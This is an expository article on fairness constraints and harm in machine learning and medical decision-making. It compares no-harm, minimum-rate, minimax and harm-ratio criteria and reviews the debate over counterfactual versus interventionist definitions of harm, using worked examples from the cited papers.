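Many fairness methods try to equalize some rate across groups but don't use a no-harm constraint, so they can make a group worse off without benefiting anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*.

They imagine software that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Developers can reduce the gap by relabelling some Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", starting with those whose predictions are least certain. This finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Once further relabelling would cause too many false alarms, the developers can still close the rest of the gap by relabelling white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", but this leaves more white patients undiagnosed without helping Black patients.

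A method that maximises accuracy subject to equal rates tends to do both, because changing the least certain labels in each group reduces accuracy the least. Reports often hide the result because they give only the gap between groups, not each group's rate.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints instead. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, write such a constraint as

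H_g ≤ h for every group g

where H_g is the group's rate of some bad outcome, such as a missed cancer, and h is the highest rate that the people responsible will accept. The reference is now a fixed standard, and a group suffers a loss when its rate is above it. Mittelstadt and colleagues would let one group's results get worse only if another group could not improve otherwise, but the inequality itself doesn't require this.

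### The worst-off group

A minimax rule needs no standard or reference system. It chooses whichever available system has the lowest rate of bad outcomes in its worst-off group:

minimise, over the available systems, the largest H_g

Researchers usually apply it to prediction errors. Losses to other groups don't count unless they make one of those groups the worst-off.

The rules can give different results for the same systems. Suppose the current software misses 5% of future cancers in group A and 30% in group B, and a hospital could replace it with system X, Y or Z.

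| System | Missed in A | Missed in B | Does a group lose? | At most 20% in each? | Equal rates? | Worst group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5% | 30% | – | No | No | 30% |
| X | 15% | 20% | Yes | Yes | No | 20% |
| Y | 5% | 21% | No | No | No | 21% |
| Z | 30% | 30% | Yes | No | Yes | 30% |

The minimum standard and the minimax rule both favour X, although it triples the rate in group A. Only Y satisfies the no-harm constraint. The minimax rule ranks the current software and Z equally, although Z makes group A worse off without helping anyone.

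### The harm ratio

All these rules require someone to choose the groups. In *Harm Ratio*, Ebadian, Freeman and Shah (2024) avoid this by considering every possible group. They study decisions that affect several people, such as elections and city budgets. They measure harm against what a person could have had if the decision had ignored someone else's interests.

Let o be the chosen outcome and o′ an alternative. The individual harm ratio is at most α if there are no two people i and j, and no alternative o′, such that

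½ × uᵢ(o′) > α × uᵢ(o)

and everyone except i and j is at least as well off under o′. With α = 1, person i has a complaint only if ignoring j would more than double i's utility.

Suppose three people divide three goods. The first person values only good 1, the second values goods 1 and 2, and the third values all three. Each good is worth 1 to anyone who values it. They share good 1 equally, the second person takes good 2, and the third takes good 3. The first person gets a utility of 1/3 and the others get 4/3 each, and nobody would prefer another's share. But if they ignored the second person, the first could have all of good 1 while the third took the other two. The first person's utility would triple and the third's would rise from 4/3 to 2, so the harm ratio is 3/2.

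For groups, S is the set of people who complain and T is the set of people whose interests the alternative ignores. The factor of ½ becomes the size of S divided by the size of S and T combined. Under this version, people can have complaints that they lack under the individual version. Suppose an outcome gives three people utilities of 1, 1 and 0, and the only alternative gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 1. The third person has no individual complaint, because the alternative hurts two others. Under the group version, the third person does have a complaint, because the factor is a third, and a third of 1 is more than 0.

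Ebadian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the outcome with the largest product of utilities has a group harm ratio of 1, which means that no group has a complaint. These conditions hold, for example, when people can choose lotteries over a finite list of outcomes.

Calculating the harm ratio requires knowing every person's utility under every outcome. Voters can report something like this, but patients can't say how they would have fared on another drug, so the ratio still requires the joint distribution. A person can also have a complaint about an outcome that improved their life, so the ratio doesn't measure whether people are worse off than under a default.

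### How often fairness methods make groups worse off

Tan and colleagues tested 13 methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset had two groups, such as men and women or people with lighter and darker skin. In one dataset, the groups were birds photographed against land and birds photographed against water. One method could not handle one dataset, which left 90 combinations. In 29 of these, both groups did better on test data than under the ordinary model, and in 39 both did worse. In nine, the disadvantaged group gained while the other lost, and in 13 the reverse happened.

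RandAugment, which randomly changes the training images and was not designed for fairness, improved results for both groups on all seven datasets. GroupDRO, a minimax method, raised the worse-off group's score on two datasets and lowered it on the other five. Most of these drops were less than a point, so chance may explain some of them.

A favourable result on one sample often did not carry over to another. With a method called DFR, both groups gained on all seven datasets when measured on the data Tan and colleagues used to select models, but on only two when measured on the test data.

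Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, found a different pattern in software that works from tables of personal data. They ran each of eight methods 20 times on each of 32 tasks, such as predicting whether someone has good credit. Each task involved one sensitive attribute. For each of the 256 combinations of method and task, they checked how often each group received the favourable prediction.

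| Rate of favourable predictions | Rose significantly | No significant change | Fell significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged group | 7.4% | 40.6% | 52.0% |
| Unprivileged group | 64.1% | 32.8% | 3.1% |

Most of these methods therefore violated a no-harm constraint for the privileged group in many tasks, though they did help the unprivileged group. Chen and colleagues then applied the best recent method to the unprivileged group alone. That group kept its gains, the privileged group lost nothing, and the overall rate of favourable predictions was only 0.01 higher than when they applied the method to everyone.

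A favourable prediction can be bad for the person who receives it, since someone who can't repay a loan may be better off without it. The value of a loan can also differ between groups. Suppose a bank approves 60% of applicants in group A, for whom a loan is worth 1 on average, and 50% in group B, for whom it is worth 2. Group A is worse off, with an average utility of 0.6 against 1.0, but a regulator who looks only at approval rates thinks B is disadvantaged. If the regulator requires equal rates and the bank settles on 55%, group A's average falls to 0.55. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, prove that such a constraint helps the disadvantaged group if the regulator identifies that group correctly.

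### Why measure harm by group?

A randomised trial can reveal a loss to a group, as it can reveal interventionist harm. The no-harm constraint also prevents gains to one group from cancelling losses to another, as they can in an overall average.

The groups are often ones that the law protects, such as those defined by sex, race or age. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) points out that a court in a discrimination case may ask whether the decision-maker could have achieved its goal with less inequality. Group averages under the alternative systems help to answer that question without establishing what would have happened to any one applicant.

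Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, argue from consent. Patients who disclose their HIV status or sexual practices to a prediction tool expect more accurate predictions in return. If using that information makes the tool less accurate for people who give the same answers, these patients would do better to withhold it.

### Losses inside a group

Suppose a new system raises the scores of 100 people in a group by 20 points and lowers the scores of the other 100 by 20. The average effect is zero, so the group as a whole counts as unharmed. But half its members are worse off, and the expected harm is 10 points per person.

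The verdict can change if someone divides the 200 into two groups of 100.

| Gainers in each new group | Average effects | Does a group lose? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0 and 0 | No |
| 60 and 40 | +4 and −4 | Yes |
| 100 and 0 | +20 and −20 | Yes |

Suriyakumar and colleagues give an example in which a general model misclassifies 20 of the 60 people in a group. A personalised model gets those 20 right but misclassifies a different 20. They describe this as a violation of their conditions, but the conditions require only that the group's error rate doesn't rise, so the example meets them.

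Developers don't need to rely on averages in this case. If the correct label is known and doesn't depend on the prediction, they can run both models on each person's record and count the people whom only the old model classified correctly. Ustun and colleagues' significance test already uses such counts. The missing potential outcome becomes a problem when harm depends on what happens to people after the decision, such as whether a patient recovers.

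Group rules can encourage unequal treatment within a group. Wilms and Heitz show that the most efficient way to meet a group requirement is sometimes to accept people with a low chance of success and reject members of the same group with a higher chance.

### Redrawing the groups

With real data, too, the verdict on harm can depend on how people are grouped. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a model, with and without information about age and sex, to detect sleep apnoea in 1,152 patients. They report training errors for six groups, and combining these gives the errors for broader groups.

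| Group | Patients | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 475 | 28.2% | 27.0% |
| Men | 677 | 14.8% | 14.2% |
| Under 30 | 97 | 30.9% | 26.7% |
| 30 to 60 | 751 | 21.4% | 20.8% |
| Over 60 | 304 | 14.4% | 13.7% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |

An auditor who checks only by sex, or only by age, finds that every group gains, but one who combines the two finds that young men and older women lose. These losses are small, about one extra error among the young men and three among the older women, but Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the losses also appear in test data.

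Ustun and colleagues compare this problem to gerrymandering, and apply their guarantees to the smallest groups that the sensitive attributes define. As with stochastic dominance, splitting groups can change the verdict on the whole system from "no harm" to "harm" but not back, because when a group that loses on average is split, at least one of the parts must also lose on average. But moving a boundary between groups can change the verdict in either direction.

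Splitting also has limits. Developers can use only recorded features, and 20 yes-or-no features already define more than a million groups, most of which would contain nobody in an ordinary trial. Small losses are also hard to detect in small groups, because detecting a loss of one percentage point generally takes about 100 times as many people as detecting a loss of ten points. Even a group of one doesn't solve the problem, because we still observe only one outcome for that person.

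Sometimes the records don't include sex or race. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) proposes a method that divides people into groups without this information. The judgment about harm then depends on the groups the method produces, which may not match any group that the law protects.

### When no group may lose

A no-harm constraint rules out any change that makes even one group worse off. Suppose a new system is tested on ten equal groups, and it raises average scores by 10 points in nine of them and lowers them by one point in the tenth. The overall average rises by 8.9 points, but the constraint forbids the change. Dividing people into finer groups makes this outcome more likely. If each of 12 groups independently had a 95% chance of not losing, the chance that none of them lost would be only 54%.

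Developers can sometimes preserve a new system's gains by keeping the old system for the group that would lose. Suriyakumar and colleagues examine a model that predicts deaths among 2,066 critically ill patients with kidney injury. Adding sex and race reduced the error rate by 1.4 percentage points overall but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men recorded as neither Black nor white. Using the model without sex and race for those two groups removes both losses.

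This requires a system that can treat groups differently. With a single system for everyone, removing one group's loss may create a loss for another. In a dataset of cardiac patients, Suriyakumar and colleagues found that a model did worse for older men when it used age and sex as separate features. Using each combination of age and sex as a feature removed that loss but made the model worse for older women.

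Scarce resources create a similar conflict. A clinic that can follow up a fixed number of patients can give one group more places only by taking them from another. Goethals and colleagues show that minimising the worst-off group's rate of missed cancers leads to equal rates in this case, because the clinic can reduce the highest rate by moving places from any group with a lower rate. Each move violates the no-harm constraint if the reference is the current allocation.

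Mittelstadt and colleagues accept some losses of this kind. American colleges have historically given prestigious men's sports teams far more money than women's teams, and most could not afford to fund every team at that level. A no-harm constraint measured against current budgets would forbid any cut that left the men's teams worse off, however much the women's teams gained.

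## Counterfactual utilities that experiments can estimate

The no-harm constraint compares group averages, not individual outcomes. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2026) keeps part of the individual comparison. It lets a decision-maker care about what would have happened to a person under other actions, but only in ways that the outcome distributions determine.

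### Additive utilities

An ordinary utility depends on the action and the outcome that follows it, whereas a counterfactual utility depends on the action and all of a person's potential outcomes. With two actions and two possible outcomes, a counterfactual utility consists of eight numbers, one for each combination of action and response type.

A counterfactual utility is additive if it is a sum of terms that each involve the action and only one potential outcome:

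u(d; y₀, y₁) = w₀(d, y₀) + w₁(d, y₁)

Here d is the action, y₀ and y₁ are the person's outcomes under the default and under treatment, and the decision-maker chooses the values of w₀ and w₁. With more actions, there are more terms.

Suppose a doctor subtracts 0.2 for treating anyone who would have recovered untreated. This utility penalises unnecessary treatment and is additive. If the doctor instead subtracts 0.2 only when such a patient is treated and fails to recover, the utility penalises counterfactual harm. It is then no longer additive, because the deduction depends on two potential outcomes at once.

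The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a trial can estimate the expected value of any additive utility by averaging the term for each potential outcome separately.

### Gain equality

Li and Pearl (2019) had already found a condition of this kind for two actions and two outcomes in *Unit Selection Based on Counterfactual Logic*. In one of their examples, a search engine company is deciding whether to recommend an advertisement to a group of users, and it assigns a satisfaction score to each response type. In a trial, 40% of users click with the recommendation and 50% without it, so between 10% and 50% of users would click only without it.

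| Response type | Score | Fewest put off | Li and Pearl's figures | Most put off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks only with the recommendation | 2 | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Clicks either way | 1 | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Clicks neither way | −1 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Clicks only without it | −2 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| **Average score** | | **−0.3** | **−0.3** | **−0.3** |

The company can work out from the trial, without knowing anyone's response type, that it should not recommend the advertisement. Li and Pearl contrast this with a common shortcut, which multiplies 40% by 2 and subtracts 50% to get +0.3. The shortcut weights the two click rates wrongly.

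To see why the average stays the same, let B be the score for people who benefit, H for people who are worse off, E for people with the good outcome either way, and N for people with it neither way. With p and q as the rates of the good outcome with and without the action, and h as the harm rate,

average score = (B − N)p + (E − B)q + N + (B + H − E − N)h

Only the last term involves h, and it is zero when B + H = E + N, a condition that Li and Pearl call gain equality. The example meets this condition, since 2 − 2 = 1 − 1. If the click rates stay fixed, adding one person who is put off and one who is won over means removing one person of each unaffected type. Under gain equality, this swap leaves the total unchanged.

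A decision may still be possible when gain equality fails slightly. Li and Pearl also describe a mobile carrier that offers discounts to customers who might leave. The carrier gains $100 from a customer who stays only because of the offer, loses $60 on one who would have stayed anyway, and loses $140 on one whom the offer drives away. Customers who leave regardless cost nothing. The last term is 20h dollars. In one group, about 75% stay with the offer and 50% without it, so the average payoff is −5 + 20h. Since h cannot exceed 25%, the offer never makes money there. In another group, with rates of about 25% and 15%, the average payoff is 1 + 20h, which is always positive.

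*Epsilon-Identifiability of Causal Quantities* (2023) extends gain equality to quantities that data determine only approximately and points out that decision-makers usually care only whether the payoff is positive or negative.

### The identification theorem

Koch and Imai prove that the data identify the difference in expected utility between every pair of policies if and only if the utility is additive, apart from an optional extra term that does not depend on the action. Their theorem assumes that the data come from a trial, or from records that include every feature affecting both the choice of action and the outcome, and that people with any given features had some chance of each action. It covers any finite number of actions and outcomes and makes no assumption about how a person's potential outcomes are related.

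One direction follows from averaging each term separately. The extra term may involve several potential outcomes at once, but it does not depend on the decision, so it cancels when we compare two policies.

For the other direction, take two actions and two outcomes, and let B, H, E and N now stand for each type's gain in utility from treatment instead of the default. Consider two populations:

- In the first, half the people recover either way and half recover neither way.
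- In the second, half recover only with treatment and half recover only without it.

A trial would find 50% recovery in both arms in either population, so it cannot tell them apart. If a trial always identifies the average gain from treatment, that gain must be the same in both populations:

(E + N)/2 = (B + H)/2

This is gain equality again. Any gains that satisfy it can be written as

gain = N + (B − N)y₁ + (H − N)y₀

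with 1 for recovery and 0 for no recovery. Each term involves at most one potential outcome, so the utility is additive up to a term that is the same for both actions. The general proof uses the same idea, that populations with the same outcome distributions must give the same answer.

Sarvet and Stensrud had also applied gain equality to gains from treatment and shown that it suffices for choosing between two treatments. To estimate the expected utility of each action, and not only the difference between them, a decision-maker needs gain equality to hold separately for the utilities under treatment and those under the default.

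With three actions and two outcomes, a counterfactual utility has 24 values, and checking by hand whether it is additive is tedious. Koch and Imai turn the check into a set of linear equations that has a solution exactly when the utility is additive. Their check needs no data. By contrast, they describe Li and Pearl's algorithm in *Unit Selection with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) as a numerical test that uses experimental data.

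Assumptions about response types can let experiments estimate more counterfactual utilities. If outcomes take two values and the actions can be ordered so that nobody does worse under a later one, every counterfactual utility becomes additive. But a treatment that comes after the default in that order harms nobody, so the assumption doesn't help a doctor decide how much weight to give to harm.

### Two actions and the loss of "do no harm"

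Harm-penalised utility is not additive. If recovery is worth 1, then B is 1, H is −(1 + λ), and E and N are both zero, so gain equality holds only if λ is zero.

A doctor could try to keep the extra weight on harm by changing the other values. Suppose B is 1 and H is −3, so a harm counts three times as much as a benefit. Gain equality then holds if E and N are both −1. In the trial with recovery rates of 49% and 21%, the average gain from treatment is −1 + 2 × 0.28 = −0.44, whatever the harm rate.

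But a doctor with an ordinary utility who values a recovery at 2 and subtracts 1 for every treatment would have the same gains. The extra weight on harm is therefore equivalent to a fixed penalty for treating people, and this doctor would withhold the drug even if it harmed nobody.

Koch and Imai prove that, with two actions, every additive utility ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary utility. The gain from treatment is the sum of a term in y₁ and a term in y₀, so an ordinary utility can assign the first to treatment and the second, with its sign reversed, to the default. For example, a doctor who counts 1 for a recovery and subtracts r as regret when the patient would have recovered under the other option makes the same decisions as one who values a recovery at 1 + r and ignores regret.

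A utility can violate gain equality without being averse to harm. *Unit Selection* (Li and Pearl, 2022) scores a vaccine at +1 for each person it protects and −1 for everyone else, including people it does not affect, and applies this scoring to two imaginary groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Infected without the vaccine | 70% | 70% |
| Infected with the vaccine | 40% | 30% |
| Infected only because of the vaccine | 5% | 25% |
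| Average score | −0.3 | +0.3 |

Li and Pearl conclude that only group 2 should get the vaccine. Yet B + H is 0 and E + N is −2, so the score rises with the harm rate. If the vaccine harmed nobody in group 2 and the infection rates stayed the same, the score would fall to −0.2, and group 2 would not get the vaccine under the rule. This seems perverse, and it happens because the score penalises an ineffective dose as heavily as a harmful one.

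### A judge with three options

With three or more actions, additive utilities can express preferences that no ordinary utility can. In Koch and Imai's example, a judge can release an arrestee without conditions, release them under supervision, or detain them until trial. Detention prevents any crime. Forty percent of the arrestees would commit no crime if released without conditions, and 45% would commit none under supervision.

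Koch and Imai measure losses, so lower numbers are better. They assign a loss of 1 to a crime, 0.03 to supervision and 0.3 to detention. If nothing else matters, the average loss is 0.6 for release, 0.58 for supervision and 0.3 for detention, so the judge detains everyone.

Now suppose the judge also regrets being needlessly harsh. Detaining someone costs an extra r for each milder option under which that person would have committed no crime. Supervising someone costs an extra r/10 if the person would have committed no crime when released without conditions. Each extra cost depends on the action and one potential outcome, so the loss is additive:

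- **Release:** 0.6
- **Supervision:** 0.58 + 0.04r
- **Detention:** 0.3 + 0.85r

The judge detains everyone if r is below about 0.35, supervises them if it is between 0.35 and 0.5, and releases them if it is higher.

An ordinary utility with a larger fixed cost of detention could lead to the same choices in this population. The difference appears when supervision becomes more or less effective, for example if r is 0.4 and the other figures stay the same.

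| Average loss | 40% commit no crime under supervision | 30% commit no crime under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Supervision | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Detention | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| **Best option** | **Release** | **Detention** |

Outcomes under release and detention are the same in both columns, so an ordinary utility must rank those two options the same way in both, but this judge reverses the ranking. The reversal is reasonable, since detention is harder to justify when something milder would have worked for more people. Koch and Imai say that utilities like this judge's reflect both the result of a decision and its difficulty, meaning how few of the alternatives would have succeeded.

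When outcomes take two values, an additive utility still reduces to an ordinary one if each option's success would count equally against choosing any of the others. That condition fails here, because the fact that someone would have behaved well on release counts ten times as heavily against detention as against supervision. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) shows that an additive utility can even make the choice between two options depend on a third that isn't available.

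### Two kinds of indifference

Koch and colleagues use two axioms to identify the limits of ordinary and additive utilities. Suppose three hospitals give every patient the same drug. The patients have the same measured features, and 49% recover in each hospital.

| | Would have recovered untreated | Recovery prevented by the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 21% | 0% |
| Hospital B | 45% | 0% |
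| Hospital C | 21% | 21% |

The first axiom, irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes, requires indifference between all three hospitals, because the same action led to the same distribution of outcomes. The second, irrelevance of counterfactual correlation, requires indifference only when the outcome distributions under the other actions also match. It allows someone to prefer A to B, where the drug achieved less, but not to prefer A to C. Combined with the standard axioms of expected utility, the first axiom permits only ordinary utilities and the second only additive ones.

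When there are only two actions, the axioms still differ, but they permit the same treatment choices. Someone who prefers A to B may think the drug was put to better use in A, but an ordinary utility can still reproduce that person's decision about whether to use it in each hospital.

Anyone who worries about counterfactual harm has a reason to reject the second axiom, because the drug prevented a fifth of the patients in hospital C from recovering and none in hospital A. The identification theorem explains why a trial cannot guide someone who cares about this difference, but it is not a reason to stop caring, and Koch and colleagues do not try to provide one. They think decision-makers should choose the utility and statisticians should work out which decisions are best under it.

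### What additive utilities cannot tell apart

The two drugs with 80% survival remain a problem for additive utilities. These can express more than ordinary utilities here because there are three options (no treatment, treatment 1 and treatment 2), but both kinds would give the same scores if the drugs swapped roles.

The judge faces similar limits. Someone who would have behaved well under either milder option adds 2r to the loss from detention, while someone who needed supervision adds only r. To count each unnecessary detention once, the judge would need to know what share of people would have committed no crime under at least one milder option. In Koch and Imai's population that share is 65%, but the outcome distributions are consistent with any figure from 45% to 85%.

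Koch and Imai also consider an extra penalty for releasing someone who then commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. This penalty depends on two potential outcomes of the same person, so it is not additive. Such people make up 25% of the population in the example, but the outcome distributions are consistent with any share from 5% to 45%. A judge who included only the penalties that can be estimated from data would therefore add one for needless detention but none for failing to supervise, which makes release look better than it does under the judge's full preferences.

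## Whether the two approaches ever disagree that harm is present

The recovery rates of 49% and 21% come from an example that Mueller and Pearl designed to show that comparing averages can miss a dangerous drug. In the example, 21% of men would live without the drug and die with it, and they think only counterfactual reasoning can reveal this. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that comparing averages on the same data reveals the same harm, and they prove that the two approaches always agree about whether harm is present. The proof is correct for two-valued outcomes, but it settles less of the dispute than they suggest.

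### A trial and a survey

Mueller and Pearl imagine a trial of a drug for a deadly disease, followed by a survey of 2,000 men and 2,000 women who decided for themselves whether to take it. Seventy percent of each sex chose the drug.

| Survival rate | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, with the drug | 49% | 48.9% |
| Trial, without the drug | 21% | 21% |
| Survey, people who took the drug | 70% | 27% |
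| Survey, people who avoided it | 70% | 70% |
| Survey, everyone | 70% | 39.9% |

In the trial, the drug raises survival by 28 points in both sexes, and the harm rate could be anything from 0 to 21%. To narrow this range, Mueller and Pearl use a result from Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, who derived the tightest limits on the rate of benefit that a trial and a survey together allow. For harm, the limits are

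max(0, q − p, r − p, q − r) ≤ P(harm) ≤ min(q, 1 − p, 1 − s, s − (p − q))

Here p and q are the survival rates in the trial with and without the drug, and r is the overall survival rate in the survey. The share of people in the survey who either took the drug and lived or did not take it and died is s.

For men, the important term is r − p, which is 70% − 49% = 21%. More men live when they choose for themselves than when everyone gets the drug, and the difference must come from men who avoid it, because men who would take it anyway fare the same in both situations. At least 21% of men therefore avoid the drug and live, but would die if they took it. The trial showed that the harm rate is at most 21%, so it is exactly 21%.

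For women, the last upper limit on the benefit rate is 27.9%, the share who either took the drug and lived or avoided it and died. Only these women could be ones who would live with the drug and die without it. The average effect, which equals the benefit rate minus the harm rate, is also 27.9 points, so the harm rate is zero.

Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man faces a difficult decision. They add that an investigator with only the trial data would have dismissed sex as irrelevant, because men and women responded alike.

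### What patients would have chosen

Sarvet and Stensrud object that Mueller and Pearl used the survey in the counterfactual analysis but not in the comparison of averages. People in the survey chose their own treatment, so it shows which treatment each patient preferred, which the trial did not record. The trial assigned treatment at random, but if both studies cover the same population, 70% of the men in each arm would have chosen the drug and 30% would have declined it.

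As in the earlier calculation, subtracting the survey's survivors from the trial's gives the effect on each group. The survey survivors who took the drug account for all the survivors in the treated arm, and those who avoided it account for all the survivors in the untreated arm. So every man who would decline the drug dies if treated, and every man who would take it dies without it.

| Men | Share | Die with the drug | Die without it | Effect on deaths |
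|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would take the drug | 70% | 30% | 100% | −70 points |
| Would decline it | 30% | 100% | 30% | +70 points |
| All men | 100% | 51% | 79% | −28 points |

The bottom row matches the trial, and the table also reproduces the harm rate. The drug cannot harm men who would take it, because none of them would live without it. Of the 30% of men who would decline it, 70% would live untreated and all would die if treated, so the harm rate is 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%.

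A comparison of averages therefore detects the harm and identifies the men at risk. Mueller and Pearl tell every man that he has a 21% chance of being harmed, but a man who knows whether he would have chosen the drug can work out whether his own chance is zero or 70%. Mueller and Pearl hoped that researchers would find a marker that raised survival among men to 70%. The men's own preferences are such a marker, because 70% of the men in the survey, who chose for themselves, survived.

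The same subtraction gives different results for men and women. Among women who would take the drug, 27% live with it and none without it. Among those who would decline it, all live with it and 70% without it. The drug helps both groups of women, so comparing averages also leads to the conclusion that women can take it safely.

### Why the two analyses agree

Sarvet and Stensrud then prove that, with two treatments and two outcomes, a counterfactual analysis detects harm exactly when an interventionist analysis does. This holds whether the data come from a trial alone or from a trial and a survey. The counterfactual analysis detects harm if the lowest harm rate consistent with the data is above zero. The interventionist analysis detects harm if the data imply that some group does worse on average with the treatment. With a trial alone, the only group is the whole population. With a trial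 and a survey, the groups are the people who would take the treatment and those who would decline it.

The result follows from the terms in the lower limit. Giving everyone the drug instead of letting people choose changes the treatment only of those who would decline it. Likewise, letting people choose instead of withholding the drug from everyone changes the treatment only of those who would take it. So

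r − p = (share who would decline) × (their survival without the drug − their survival with it)

q − r = (share who would take it) × (their survival without the drug − their survival with it)

The remaining term, q − p, is the sum of these two. The lower limit is the largest of the three terms, or zero if none is positive, so it is above zero exactly when at least one group does worse with the drug. For men, the first two terms are 0.21 and −0.49.

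The survey raises the lower limit only when the drug helps one of the groups and hurts the other, as Sarvet and Stensrud showed in their original article. In that case, the survey also helps someone who only wants to save as many lives as possible, because they can treat just the group that benefits.

The proof relies on four assumptions:

- People fare the same on a treatment whether they choose it or a trial assigns it to them.
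- The trial assigns treatment at random.
- Outside the trial, people receive the treatment they intend to have.
- People in the trial and in the survey have the same mix of potential outcomes and intentions.

Applying the results to future patients also requires assuming that intentions will stay related to outcomes in the same way. Mueller and Pearl suggest that rumours of unexpected deaths may have put some people off the drug. If the rumours spread, some of the men who need the drug will start to decline it, and the figures for men who decline it will be out of date.

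Mueller and Pearl compare counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which they call indispensable even for analysing real quantities. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that mathematicians have often proved the same results without imaginary numbers. They similarly show that detecting harm in the men's example requires only averages that an experiment could measure.

### More than two outcomes

The two approaches can disagree once outcomes have three or more levels. In Lu and colleagues' example with three outcomes, the action must leave at least 20% of people worse off, so a counterfactual analysis finds harm. But if the middle outcome scores above 0.5, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, the action also has the higher average. It is then not harmful under Sarvet and Stensrud's definition of interventionist harm, which compares average utilities.

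An interventionist could respond by checking the share of people below each threshold as well as the average. This tests for first-order stochastic dominance, and it restores the agreement because each threshold divides the outcomes into two groups. Because the test needs only the outcome distributions, Sarvet and Stensrud could still say that detecting harm does not require counterfactuals, but they would need a different definition of interventionist harm.

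### Detecting harm and deciding what to do

Even with two outcomes, the result is only about detection. Harm may still be present when neither analysis detects it. For example, neither analysis detects harm from either of the two drugs with 80% survival, although one of them kills patients who would have recovered untreated.

The analyses can also disagree about how much harm there is. Both detect harm among the non-carriers in the genetic-marker example, where the average loss is 14 points but the harm rate could be anywhere from 14% to 42%.

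Sarvet and Stensrud write that people who accept counterfactuals and people who reject them will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. But agreeing on whether harm is detected does not guarantee equivalent decisions. The imaginary observational study that Watson and Beckers add to the trial shows this. The recovery rates below split its patients by intention.

| Patients | Share | Recover with the drug | Recover without it | Possible harm rate |
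|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would take the drug | 70% | 40% | 10% | 0 to 10% |
| Would decline it | 30% | 70% | 47% | 0 to 30% |

The drug raises the recovery rate in both groups, so neither analysis detects harm. Dawid and Senn would treat everyone. A doctor who gives harm an extra weight of λ = 2 should treat a group only if its harm rate is below half the average effect. For patients who would take the drug, that threshold is 15% and the harm rate cannot exceed 10%, so this doctor treats them. For patients who would decline it, the threshold is about 12% and the harm rate could be 30%. A doctor who assumes the worst would leave these patients untreated, and fewer of them would recover than if they had taken the drug.

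In their original article, Sarvet and Stensrud argue against counterfactual utilities on the grounds that more people will generally die if policymakers use them. This argument also implies that the two approaches sometimes lead to different decisions. The remaining disagreement is about how much a death caused by treatment should count, and no result about detecting harm can resolve it.

### Why the men's harm rate is exact

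Mueller and Pearl get a figure of exactly 21%, whereas a trial and a survey normally give only a range. Dividing people by what they would choose, like dividing them by any other feature, narrows the range to a single figure only if one of the two options has a certain outcome in each group, as Dawid and Senn showed. This holds for the men in the example, since every man who would decline the drug dies with it and every man who would take it dies without it. Sarvet and Stensrud remark that these men were exceptionally good at avoiding the option that was certain to kill them.

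The women's example also depends on certainty, since no woman who would take the drug survives without it and every woman who would decline it survives with it. In the journal version of their paper, Mueller and Pearl call the example "merely an extreme case concocted to explain the origin of the bound-narrowing effect".

With less extreme figures, the survey can reveal harm without determining its rate. Suppose 60% of the surveyed men who took the drug had survived, and 60% of those who avoided it. Of the men who would decline the drug, 60% would then survive without it and 23% with it. Both analyses would still detect harm, but the harm rate could be anything from 11% to 21%.

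Sarvet and Stensrud also prove that whenever a trial and a survey determine a positive harm rate exactly, each of the two groups contains either nobody whom the treatment would harm or nobody whom it would help. A doctor who knows what the patient would have chosen therefore doesn't need to weigh benefit against harm, and λ makes no difference to the decision. This applies to Mueller and Pearl's example, in which the harm rate is known exactly.

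When there is a trade-off, doctors may not need an exact harm rate. Dawid and Senn give another example showing that the harm rate can remain unknown even with a survey. Watson and Beckers point out that the limits on the harm rate in that example are already narrow enough to justify treatment for any λ below 2.33, including the value of 2 that Dawid and Senn use.

### Whether the trial and the survey match

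Both analyses of the men's data require the trial and the survey to describe the same kind of men. Dawid and Senn doubt that they do, and the differences between the two halves of the TARGET study give their doubts some support.

A mismatch between the men in the trial and those in the survey could make the drug appear harmful. Suppose the men in the trial were sicker, and this lowered survival by 21 points in both arms. Among men like those in the survey, survival would then be 70% with the drug and 42% without it. The average effect is still 28 points, but the drug might harm nobody. For example, men who would take it could have survival rates of 70% with it and 30% without it, while 70% of those who would decline it live either way. Using the uncorrected trial figures in the subtraction would still give a harm rate of 21%.

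Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Personalized Decision Making under Concurrent-Controlled RCT Data*, examine this problem. They note that medical trials rarely report the two recovery rates separately. Researchers distrust each rate because of selective recruitment and placebo effects, but expect these distortions to cancel in the difference. If investigators can rely only on the difference, a survey can still lower the maximum harm rate, but it can no longer raise the minimum. (The note misprints the minimum, which should be zero whenever the average effect is positive.)

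For men, the harm rate could then be anything from 0 to 30%, so a counterfactual analysis no longer detects harm. An interventionist analysis doesn't detect it either, because the subtraction can't be done without the separate rates. For women, the harm rate is still exactly zero, because that result depends only on the survey and the average effect. The finding that no women are harmed therefore depends on weaker assumptions than the finding that some men are.

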